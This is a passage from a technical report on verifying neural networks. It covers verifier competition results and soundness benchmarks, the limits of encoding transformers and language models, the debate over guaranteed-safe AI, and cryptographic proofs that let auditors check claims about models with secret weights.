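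The 2025 competition shows how much these counts depend on the rules. Its organisers noticed for the first time that a counterexample could violate a claim on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool, 2025 | Errors with no tolerance | Errors with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
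| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The tolerance added 433 errors, and each tool lost exactly as many accepted proofs as it gained errors. So all the extra errors were "unsat" verdicts overturned by almost-valid counterexamples. Some of those verdicts may have been correct for the query as written, and the 2026 rule prevents correct verdicts from being overturned this way.

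A comparison of the two years is weak evidence of whether the tools have improved. NeuralSAT went from 5 errors to 94, although both reports list the same version of its code. One possible cause is the exact check on inputs. The safeNLP boxes have 60 limits each, and rounding a single coordinate to just outside its limit now invalidates a counterexample. nnenum, which had no errors in 2025, also made most of its errors on safeNLP.

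### Benchmarks with known answers

For most benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the SAT ReLU benchmark so that they are known. Its networks are built from 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution. Each formula has between 2 and 100 true/false variables and a list of clauses that must all hold.

A small example shows how a network can represent a formula. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", take the neuron

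u = ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3)

If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, u is 1 at (0, 1, 0), where the clause fails, and 0 for every other combination. The output y1 = 1 − (the sum of all such neurons) therefore equals 1 only if every clause holds.

The verifier also considers fractions, however, and when every variable is 0.5, u is 0 and the clause seems to hold. So a second output, y2, adds up

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

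over all the variables. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The query is y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which is sat exactly when the formula has a solution. A formula with c clauses and v variables needs c + 2v neurons, the same number as in Manino's networks. At inputs of 0 and 1, the example involves only small whole numbers, so a tool that gets such a problem wrong can't blame rounding in the network.

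α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems without an error. CORA answered all 100 and got one wrong. It correctly proved that the 50 formulas without a solution have none, so its error was on a formula that has one. SuperSimple, a minimal tool meant for teaching and as a baseline, made 14 errors on these problems and none elsewhere.

The α,β-CROWN team designed SoundnessBench for a different weakness. Most verifiers look for counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation while keeping the input within the permitted region. If this search misses a violation, an unsound verifier may return "unsat" without anyone noticing. SoundnessBench contains 60 problems, some with violations that this search is unlikely to find.

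SuperSimple, which uses projected gradient descent, found none of the violations. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, and no other tool more than 14. NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. Without that error, α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, would have placed first on it, but it scored 440 points to Vibecheck's 530.

The organisers don't yet score tools against known answers, so even on these benchmarks a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds the violation. Both yearly reports list such scoring as an idea for the future.

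The vision-transformer benchmark shows why hidden violations matter. Its proposers, again the α,β-CROWN team, removed nearly all the images for which a search could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT returned "unsat" on all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool produced a valid counterexample to any of the 200. ACT received full marks and may have a better method for these networks. But it also answered every problem on the distribution-shift benchmark, and all seven of its errors there were on problems with real violations. Until another tool confirms ACT's 77 extra proofs, an auditor shouldn't rely on them.

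### What agreement between tools is worth

All 13 tools received the same queries, but "unsat" doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. VNN-LIB standardises the question but doesn't specify how strong the guarantee behind an answer must be. SobolBox bases its "unsat" verdicts on samples. NNV and n2v include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on an ordinary processor, but their 2026 entry used a machine with a graphics processor, so that guarantee may not apply to its results.

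Many of the tools are also closely related. SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library that the α,β-CROWN team wrote for its own verifier. Bright implements the same family of methods in separate code, and n2v is a Python successor to NNV, developed at the same university. Several tools also use the Gurobi optimiser.

Suppose two verifiers each return a false "unsat" on 1% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on one problem in 10,000. If half of each tool's mistakes come from a shared library, both are wrong on about one in 200. Adding a third verifier that uses the same library would barely lower that rate.

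Checking a verdict with separate code protects against programming errors, and using a different method also protects against errors in the mathematics. An auditor checking a verdict from α,β-CROWN should therefore prefer PyRAT or CORA to SuperSimple. PyRAT and CORA track zonotopes, which are sets of possible values that keep some of the relations between neurons.

Such a second opinion is hardest to get where the auditor needs it most. On ACAS Xu, five tools each proved all 139 true claims. On a set of image classifiers chosen partly because they were hard for α,β-CROWN, α,β-CROWN proved 27 claims and PyRAT proved six, which leaves at least 21 of α,β-CROWN's proofs without confirmation from PyRAT.

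Agreement between tools also can't expose a mistake they share, such as answering a query that doesn't match the claim or missing the hidden behaviour in Szász and colleagues' networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the code that runs a network. The paper instead tests eight general software verifiers on 912 examples written in C.

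### A verifier written with an AI model

Vibecheck came second in both tracks. In the regular track it scored 2,278.6 and solved 3,108 problems, compared with 2,344.0 and 3,164 for α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI model writes from instructions in ordinary language, often without a person reading all the code.

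Vibecheck received no penalties in either track, while α,β-CROWN received at least one. The two benchmarks designed to test correctness contain at least 95 problems with violations. Vibecheck found 89 violations there and received no penalty for a false proof. This is good evidence, but 95 problems are a small sample, and Vibecheck's false-proof rate on similar problems could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

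An auditor's network may also differ from the competition's. Many of the benchmarks date from earlier years, so developers can test a tool against public networks and past results until the errors disappear. This is true of every entrant, but it matters more for Vibecheck if nobody has reviewed its code in full. A certificate would help, but Vibecheck's description in the competition report doesn't mention one.

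It isn't clear how independent Vibecheck is of the older tools. Its code is new, but its methods are mostly established ones, including the slope optimisation that α,β-CROWN uses, and the AI model may have been trained on the public code of other verifiers. Agreement between Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN is therefore probably weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than agreement between α,β-CROWN and PyRAT.

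Vibecheck shows that a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly. An auditor could commission one for a particular model and use it mainly to search for violations, which are easy to check.

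## How large a network can be encoded

Most VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks use networks with fewer than 10 million weights, and the largest network has 138 million. Widely used language models have billions. A network's size can prevent an auditor from checking a claim in four ways: the problem may be too large to write down, the query too hard to solve, the certificate too long to check, or the claim impossible to state as a query.

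### Writing the arithmetic as bits

Bit-vector solvers rewrite arithmetic as a formula over single bits, which takes the most space of any encoding. A layer that connects 784 inputs to 128 neurons computes 784 × 128 = 100,352 products. If the inputs and weights are 8-bit numbers, each product consists of up to 64 bit-products, each multiplying one bit of the input by one bit of the weight, so the layer needs up to about 6.4 million bit-products. A language model with 7 billion weights uses each weight roughly once per token (a word or part of a word), so at 8 bits a single token needs up to about 4.5 × 10^11 bit-products.

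Because the weights are known constants, multiplying by them takes only additions, which shrinks the formula. By the earlier estimates for a neuron with 784 inputs, multiplying an input by a known weight takes about 120 gates, and adding the result to the other products takes about 84 more. Multiplying two unknown numbers takes about 314 gates before the result is added to anything.

The small layer therefore needs about 20 million gates, and the 7-billion-weight model needs about 1.4 × 10^12 per token. The larger model's formula would fill roughly 150 terabytes if written as clauses for a SAT solver, although its weights fit in 7 gigabytes.

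Fixing part of the input also shortens the formula. In a GPT-style model, the calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a query leaves only the last token free, the verifier can run the model once on the earlier tokens and treat the results as constants. Leaving 1,000 tokens free makes the formula about 1,000 times as long.

Other encodings grow much more slowly. Linear inequalities need about one coefficient per weight, and a VNN-LIB query contains no weights because they stay in the ONNX file. A developer who can store the model can therefore also encode the problem in either of these ways.

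Certificates are harder to scale to large networks. Marabou's format stores about two multipliers per ReLU in every vector. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists VGG-16 at 13.6 million neurons, so a single vector for it would contain about 27 million numbers. The average ACAS Xu proof had 302,000 vectors, even though the network has only 300 neurons. An APTP proof would be far smaller, but the checker would have to do much of the solving.

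### Softmax, normalisation and products of activations

The count above includes only the multiplication of activations by weights. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also use three operations that are harder to encode and bound.

The first is the product of two activations. Attention compares tokens by multiplying numbers calculated from one token by numbers calculated from another. Neither factor is a constant, so the saving from known weights disappears. The bounds are also looser, because interval arithmetic treats the factors as unrelated. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x · x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives −1 to 1. In attention the factors often are related, because each token is also compared with itself.

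Softmax turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With two scores between 0 and 1, the first proportion is

e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2)

which always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic puts the numerator between 1 and e and the denominator between 2 and 2e, and so returns a range from 0.18 to 1.36. A proportion can't exceed 1, so a verifier needs a special rule for softmax to avoid even this absurd bound. A bit-level formula has a further problem, because hardware approximates exponentials and division, and the formula has to copy the approximation.

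Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. In a list of two numbers, the larger always becomes 1 and the smaller −1, however close they are. The list (1.000, 1.001) becomes (−1, 1) and (1.001, 1.000) becomes (1, −1), so changing each input by 0.001 can move each output by 2. Real models normalise hundreds of numbers and add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes such jumps unlikely. A verifier still has to prove that the standard deviation cannot get close to zero before it can give a useful bound.

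The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP avoids this step by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds constants. Its two networks are also small, with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights. One divides each small photograph into 4 patches and the other into 16, and they label 59.78% and 62.21% of unmodified test images correctly, respectively. The queries allow each colour value to change by up to 1/255. Even with these simplifications, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 claims within the limit of 100 seconds each.

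### Why the number of weights says little

VGG-16, with 138 million weights, is about 2,000 times as large as those transformers. Ladner and colleagues describe its 18 queries, which share a six-hour limit and range from a change to one colour value to changes in all 150,528. These are very different problems, even though the network is the same. VGG-16's first layer slides 64 filters of 3 by 3 positions across the image, so a single colour value can affect at most 9 × 64 = 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The other neurons in the layer keep fixed values, which the verifier can calculate once. When every colour value may change, every neuron in the layer can vary. A developer who reports a proof about a network this large should therefore also report how many inputs could change.

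Some of the other large networks have very few inputs. The cGAN benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million weights, including transformers, but each takes only five numbers as input, a distance to a vehicle and four that control the scene. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of its 21 queries. Another benchmark, TLLVerifyBench, has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million weights. Its proposer stacked separate calculations into ordinary fully connected layers so that more tools could read the networks, and many of the resulting weights are zero.

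Small networks can also be hard to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns logic puzzles into networks with at most 35,000 weights, so a verifier has to solve the puzzles to answer the queries. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes an existing query harder without changing what the network computes. It looks for stable neurons, which are always on or always off in the input region and so need no case split, and makes them unstable.

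One way to do this uses a simple identity. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU is always on and its output is z. The expression

ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z) + 1

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs can be on or off. The rewritten network has only a few more weights and two more neurons that the verifier may have to split.

The clearest evidence comes from networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen trained six image classifiers with a method that rewards tight bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness queries for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out, and those used almost 35 days of computing.

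| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unmodified images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

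Widening the first network more than doubled its timeouts, but widening made no difference at 8/255. The networks trained for larger image changes timed out less often, probably because that training favours provable behaviour more strongly, but they were less accurate. An auditor should also treat the timeouts as a gap in the evidence. The first network's true share of robust images could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%, depending on its 658 unsettled queries.

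Depth also matters, because bounds loosen from layer to layer. If a neuron adds 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input can vary over a range of width 1, interval bounds give the sum a range of width 10. In practice, independent variations mostly cancel, and the sum typically varies by about 1. If this happened in 16 consecutive layers, the bound would be 10^16 times too wide. ReLUs that stay off reduce this growth, and better bounding methods remove much of it, but a deep network with few weights can still be harder to verify than a shallow one with many.

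### Language models and their inputs

A claim about a language model usually concerns all prompts of some kind. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model has to try every sequence in the worst case. It proposes restricting the claim to sets of strings with a compact description, such as all strings that match a pattern.

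Most existing work covers small changes to the embeddings of a single prompt, which are the lists of numbers the model first turns its tokens into. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) represents these changes with zonotopes. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and several directions, each multiplied by its own number β between −1 and 1. In the two-input example network, x1 is 0.5 + 0.5·β1 and x2 is 0.5 + 0.5·β2. The inputs to the two ReLUs are then 0.5·β1 + 0.5·β2 and 0.5·β1 − 0.5·β2. Their sum is β1, which lies between −1 and 1. Bounding each input with a separate interval would give −2 to 2 for the sum.

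Zonotopes pass through linear layers without loss of precision. At each non-linear operation, the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and adds a new β for the error, so the description grows as it moves through the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, taking about 1.4 minutes per sample for each of the model's 12 blocks.

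*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also covers GPT-2, checking whether the most likely next token stays the same when the embeddings move by a small distance. Calculating how the scores of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary respond to each input would take too long, so the method builds its zonotope for fewer scores. At a distance of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

These certificates are weaker than proofs because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates in the tests were false. With a factor of 2, it produced no false certificates in 450 checks on 150 different samples. An auditor could treat this as good test evidence but shouldn't record it as "unsat". Replacing one word would almost always move an embedding much further than the certified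 distance of 0.002, so a certificate probably covers no prompt except the original.

The NeuralSAT team has its own project for models of this kind, ZonoGPT, which it describes as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives three reasons why limiting how fast the output can change, as Murray's certifier does, is a poor way to cover larger regions in language models. The limit applies to distances between embeddings, while the claims to be checked are about strings. The limits of successive layers multiply, so the combined limit quickly becomes too pessimistic. A model that satisfies a strict limit also can't switch its attention sharply from one token to another, which many tasks require.

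### Certificates for chosen prompts

The largest models in this literature appear in *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025), which covers GPT-2 small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), and Llama-3.2 (3 billion). BlockCert rebuilds a model's blocks in a simple, explicit format and writes a certificate for each. The certificate records how far the rebuilt block's output differs from the original's on a set of prompts, along with checksums of the files. Anyone with the files can repeat the measurement by running a small program.

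The property is modest because the rebuilt block in every experiment is a copy of the original weights, so the differences come only from how two programs do the same arithmetic. For the first block of GPT-2, the average error on two prompts was about 2.3 × 10^−7. For TinyLlama, the perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) of a model assembled from the rebuilt blocks differed from the original's by only about 0.00006. The internal values differed more, by 2.03 on average in the worst layer. Andric calls the certificates empirical and says they give no guarantee for other inputs.

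Andric also proves a theorem in Lean about the whole model. If block i has an error of at most ε_i on every input, and block j magnifies any difference in its input by at most L_j, the total error is at most

Σ (ε_i × the product of L_j over all later blocks j)

The bound depends heavily on L. With 12 blocks and an error of 2.3 × 10^−7 in each, the total error is at most about 0.0009 if L is 2 and about 26,000 if L is 10. Andric cannot prove a useful value of L for real transformer blocks over all inputs, and measures the errors only on the chosen prompts, so neither of the theorem's conditions is certain to hold.

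BlockCert is still useful to an auditor because it gives evidence that a clean, readable version of a model behaves like the original. The auditor needs that evidence before verifying the clean version instead.

### Proofs from a model's mechanism

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a claim about every possible input, but for very small models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each transformer has 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

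Running the model on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs is feasible and proves its exact accuracy, but it takes about 2^47 operations. The weights may allow a shorter proof. The model attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the number it attends to most. The order of the first three numbers hardly matters.

The shorter proof therefore checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It bounds the model's behaviour on every other input by its worst behaviour on the simple inputs that use the same numbers. This takes about 2^25 operations, a reduction of roughly 4 million times, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.31%. An even shorter proof, with 2^21 operations, uses more of the explanation but proves an accuracy bound of only about 70%.

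The loss comes from parts of the weights that the explanation doesn't cover. They look like noise and have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless errors" and consider it a key obstacle. Some of their proofs replaced part of the model with a crude approximation and guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

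*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values such proofs as a way to test an explanation of the model, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. An auditor who only wants the average accuracy can estimate it with much less computation by testing random inputs. If the model made 8 mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%, and the size of the model would affect only the computation needed for each run. A proof is worth the extra computation when a single failure matters, because a high average accuracy doesn't rule out individual failures.

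### The dispute over guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that advanced AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

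The steering network in the Vehicle example fits this description on a small scale. Its world model is the set of assumptions about the car, the wind and the sensor, and its specification is that the car stays on the road.

Whether this can work for a large model is in dispute. Andric observes that verification tools often do not scale to modern language models, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Supporters can reply that the number of prompts is an obstacle only for verifiers that treat the model as a black box. Gross and colleagues read the weights and cut the work by a factor of millions. But their model had only one layer, its task was one that a person can understand completely, and their proof still lost 4.6 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the noise stays manageable over dozens of layers, where each layer can magnify what the previous one left unexplained.

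A guarantee also depends on the assumptions in the world model. If a gust exceeds the assumed limit, the car may leave the road even though the proof is still valid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model need not be complete. It needs only as much detail as the specification and the context of use require, and where it is uncertain it can overestimate the possible effects. This works well for cars and power grids, where engineers already have such models. For a chatbot, the surroundings include everyone who reads its answers. A model cautious enough to cover everything those people might do would allow almost any consequence, so it could not support a useful guarantee.

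A more promising approach is to verify the large model's outputs instead of the model itself. The model could propose a control action or a piece of code, and a small program could reject every proposal that lacks a proof. The model's size then doesn't matter, because nobody has to trust the model. This works only where someone can write an exact specification for the output. It seems realistic for controllers and some software, but on present evidence not for everything a large language model might write.

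### Claims without a formula

Even a perfect verifier could not check the claim "this model will not help anyone build a weapon", because there is no agreed formula for it. A VNN-LIB query can only compare numbers, such as a language model's scores for the next token, and no comparison of those scores defines "help".

The first difficulty is that the claim concerns whole answers. An author could describe a 100-token answer in VNN-LIB 2.0 by declaring the same network 100 times. Between copies, the query would have to encode the choice of a token, which for GPT-2 means an "or" with 50,257 branches. Most chatbots also choose tokens partly at random, so the claim would have to limit a probability, which VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express.

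Even if someone solved this, the query's author would still need a rule that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. A list of forbidden phrases misses paraphrases and translations. A second network could score each answer for harmfulness, and the query could ask whether any prompt leads to a score above some limit. That is a well-formed question about two networks, but "unsat" would prove only that no prompt leads to a score above the limit. The second network could give harmful answers low scores, and a verifier could not detect the error.

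Harm also depends on who reads the text. An answer helps someone if it lets them do more than they could with what they already know and can find elsewhere. The same explanation of how to store a chemical safely might help a farmer, add nothing to what an expert knows, and give a would-be attacker a missing step. A person could also spread a project over many harmless-looking questions in separate conversations, so that no single answer violates any rule. Experts disagree about how to weigh these cases, and a formula would have to settle all of them in advance.

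Developers can make narrower claims that have a precise meaning. One is that a small filter network flags every point in a stated set of boxes, as in the safeNLP benchmark. Another is that the model refused a certain number of prompts from a fixed list, under recorded settings. This is a test result and proves nothing about other prompts, but an auditor can repeat the test if the developer gives access to the model.

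## Checking a claim when the weights are secret

An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can confirm a counterexample, but needs the weights to confirm an "unsat" verdict. Developers often refuse to share them. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose model may reveal health information about the patients in its training data. Weights are also valuable trade secrets, and attackers can use them to design inputs that fool the model.

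### Contracts, visits and joint computation

A developer can give the auditor a full copy of the model under a confidentiality contract. The auditor can then compare files, rerun queries and check certificates. But the weights could still leak, and penalties under the contract would not make them secret again. A hospital may also have no right to share the weights, even under such a contract.

The auditor could instead visit the developer, run a verifier there, and leave with only the verdict and the checksums of the files. This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust the developer's computer or bring one and leave it there. The auditor can't take Marabou's certificates away either, because their equations contain the weights. Each new version of the model needs another visit.

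Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, avoid the visit with a system called SecureCROWN. The developer and the auditor jointly calculate bounds over a network without seeing each other's data, so the auditor can keep the tested image secret. The results matched those of ordinary verification and took 0.1 to 200 seconds. However, an auditor needs protection against a developer who cheats, and Zhong and colleagues point out that SecureCROWN assumes the developer follows the protocol. They also point out that third parties can't check the result later.

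### Commitments and file hashes

A cryptographic proof about secret weights starts with a commitment, a short value that the developer publishes. It has to be binding, so that the developer can't later claim to have committed to different weights, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the weights from it.

The simplest candidate is a hash of the model file. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into 64 hexadecimal digits. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same result, so the hash is binding. The hash hides the weights only if nobody can guess them. The two-input example network has eight numbers, and someone who suspected that each was −1, 0 or 1 could hash all 6,561 possible files and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to the file before hashing prevents this.

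Hashes can show that two files are identical, but not whether two different files contain the same network. Exporting a network again with a newer tool may change the version number or internal names in the file, which changes the hash even though every weight is the same. Quantisation also changes the hash, because it changes the weights themselves. From the hashes alone, an auditor can't tell a harmless re-export from a retrained model. Large ONNX models also keep their weights in separate files, so a hash of the main file may not cover the weights.

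Committing to the numbers in a fixed order and format solves the re-export problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses two public values for a language model. One is a commitment to its integer weights, and the other is a hash of everything else that affects the calculation, such as scaling factors and lookup tables. Without the hash, the developer of the example network could replace the ReLU table with one full of zeros, so that the output y was always 0 even though the committed weights had not changed. Solberg therefore insists that the company running the model must never supply these values. Anyone can recompute them for a public model, and an auditor could do so for a secret one during a single visit.

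An auditor with access to the original weights can link a quantised file to them by repeating the conversion, if the conversion program always gives the same result. Without access, the auditor would need a proof that the developer rounded every weight correctly. Zhong and colleagues use an equation for rounding inside their own proofs that would also work here:

S_new · q_old = S_old · q_new + r, with r at least 0 and less than S_old

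Here q_old and q_new are the integers that represent the same weight at the scales S_old and S_new, and r is the remainder. At a scale of 10,000, the weight 0.3 is stored as 3,000. Converting it to a scale of 16 makes the left side 48,000, which equals 10,000 · 4 + 8,000, so the new integer is 4. Such a proof would show that the quantised file came from the original, but not that it behaves like the original.

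### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For a neural network, the statement might be "the weights behind this commitment turn this input into this output". The weights and all the intermediate results stay private.

The method relies on random checks. Suppose a developer has to show that a million hidden sums are all correct. The developer can encode the errors, the differences between the claimed and correct sums, as a polynomial that is zero everywhere only if every error is zero. If any error is nonzero, the polynomial, which has a million coefficients, has fewer than a million zeros. If the auditor tests it at one random point out of about 2^254, the chance of missing an error is less than 1 in 10^70. The developer has to commit to the polynomial before learning the point, and can add random numbers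 to the calculation so that the value at that point reveals nothing about the weights. In practice, a hash of the developer's earlier messages usually replaces the auditor's random choice, so anyone can check the proof later.

Polynomials suit additions and multiplications. For other operations, such as ReLU, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. This works for integers, so most of these systems quantise the network first.

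The developer can confirm a counterexample by proving that the committed weights produce the bad output on that input. The claim that no input in a region violates the property covers every possible run in that region, so the developer must also prove that a certificate for the whole region is valid.

### Proving one run of a language model

Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a language model produced a given reply to a given prompt. Because floating-point results vary from machine to machine, Solberg replaces the model with an exact integer function that has 8-bit weights and fixed rounding at every step. The function also covers the random choice of tokens and the point where the reply stops, so a company can't cut a reply short and still prove that the model produced it.

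Sable's arithmetic wraps around at a prime of about 2.13 billion. An equation that is false for ordinary integers could therefore hold after wrapping. To rule this out, every equation in the proof comes with limits that keep both sides below the prime.

Solberg also reports figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights.

| System | Model | Weights (used per token) | Work covered by one run of the prover | Proving time | Proof size |
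|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion (all) | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion (all) | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion (3.3 billion) | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion (16.2 billion) | One next token for each of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per prompt |

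Each system ran on a single graphics processor. Checking the first proof in the table takes 18.8 seconds on one processor core. Each 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 test replies for an auditor would cost about 64 dollars and take about 26 hours of computing. That is affordable for an audit, but a company could hardly prove every customer's replies, since proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. FlashProve is cheaper in batches. For a single prompt, *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, reports 58.8 seconds to prove one token and about 21 seconds to check the proof.

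The integer function is also a slightly different model from the 16-bit original. On a standard text, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A proof from Sable is therefore evidence about a deployed model only if the company serves the integer version.

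Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it suits models whose weights are already public. It stores each block of about 8.4 million weights in a code twice as long, and any half of the code is enough to recover the weights. Each proof reveals a small random part of it, so after about 19,000 proofs a customer could calculate every weight. FlashProve avoids this with a hiding commitment, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. Its designers proved the protocol correct in Lean but only tested the programs that run it.

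Liang Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) claims to prove that replies were computed from secret weights, without an integer substitute, by proving that the rounding in each floating-point operation stays within set rules. Song claims that checking an 8 MiB proof takes 10.1 milliseconds. These results would remove Sable's main drawback if others confirm them, but so far they come from a single independent researcher.

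### Checking random paths instead

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a few neurons. The server commits to every neuron's output with a hash tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. The server can later reveal any one value and use a short list of hashes, about 20 for a million values, to prove that the value belongs to the tree.

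The auditor picks a random output neuron, asks for its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it, and uses the committed weights to recalculate the output neuron's value. The auditor then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the model's input. Checking unconnected neurons works less well because, in the experiments, a substituted model's values usually differed only in the late layers.

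The auditor will probably notice if the server used a model that behaves very differently, but a lightly retrained or more coarsely quantised copy might pass. A server could also forge neuron values. If a forged record were wrong at only one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path would hit that neuron about once in 4,096 tries, and 1,000 paths would catch it only about 22% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that convincing forgeries are hard to construct, and the natural attacks they tried on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B all failed. These results are reasonable evidence that the protocol works against a lazy or cost-cutting company, especially one that faces a penalty when caught, but not against a determined one. The protocol also reveals some weights and neuron values, so in its present form it doesn't suit secret models.

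### Proving a property for every input in a region

None of these systems can show that a network has no violations in a region. PANDA, built by Zhong and colleagues, proves local robustness while keeping the weights private. The developer first runs CROWN, the linear bound propagation method behind α,β-CROWN. The developer then commits to the weights and to every bound and line that CROWN calculated, and proves that these numbers are consistent with each other. Finding good lines takes a search, but checking them doesn't, so the search stays outside the proof.

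In the example network, the upper line for each ReLU is again (b + 1)/2. ReLU never rises above a straight line between two points on its graph, so PANDA only has to prove that the line meets ReLU at both ends of the range, where both equal 0 at b = −1 and 1 at b = 1. The rest of the proof consists of multiplications, additions and comparisons. With CROWN's limit of 1.5, PANDA could prove that y stays below 1.6, but not the original claim of 1.25.

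Curved functions such as tanh need up to four checks per line, at the two ends of the range and at the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. Either of the last two points may lie outside the range and need no check, but openly skipping it would give the auditor information about the range, and so about the weights. PANDA therefore applies the same conditions to every neuron.

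| Network | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, medical queries, ReLU | about 4,000 | 23 s | 0.8 s | 3 MB |
| Digits, 3 layers, ReLU | 1.9 million | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, ReLU | 2.9 million | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers, tanh | 2.9 million | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

Each proof covers one input and one distance ε. On the single processor core that the researchers used, proofs for 10,000 images on the third network would take about 26 days, whereas CROWN alone would take 73 minutes. The developer could shorten the proof time by using more processors.

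This is a large advance on the earlier system FairProof, which handles networks of about 100 weights. FairProof's proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and it could not run on even the smallest digit network in the tests. Another recent system, Azkaban, verifies networks with zonotopes. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban is slower than PANDA and its proofs are much larger, but it guarantees that rounding to integers cannot make a false claim pass.

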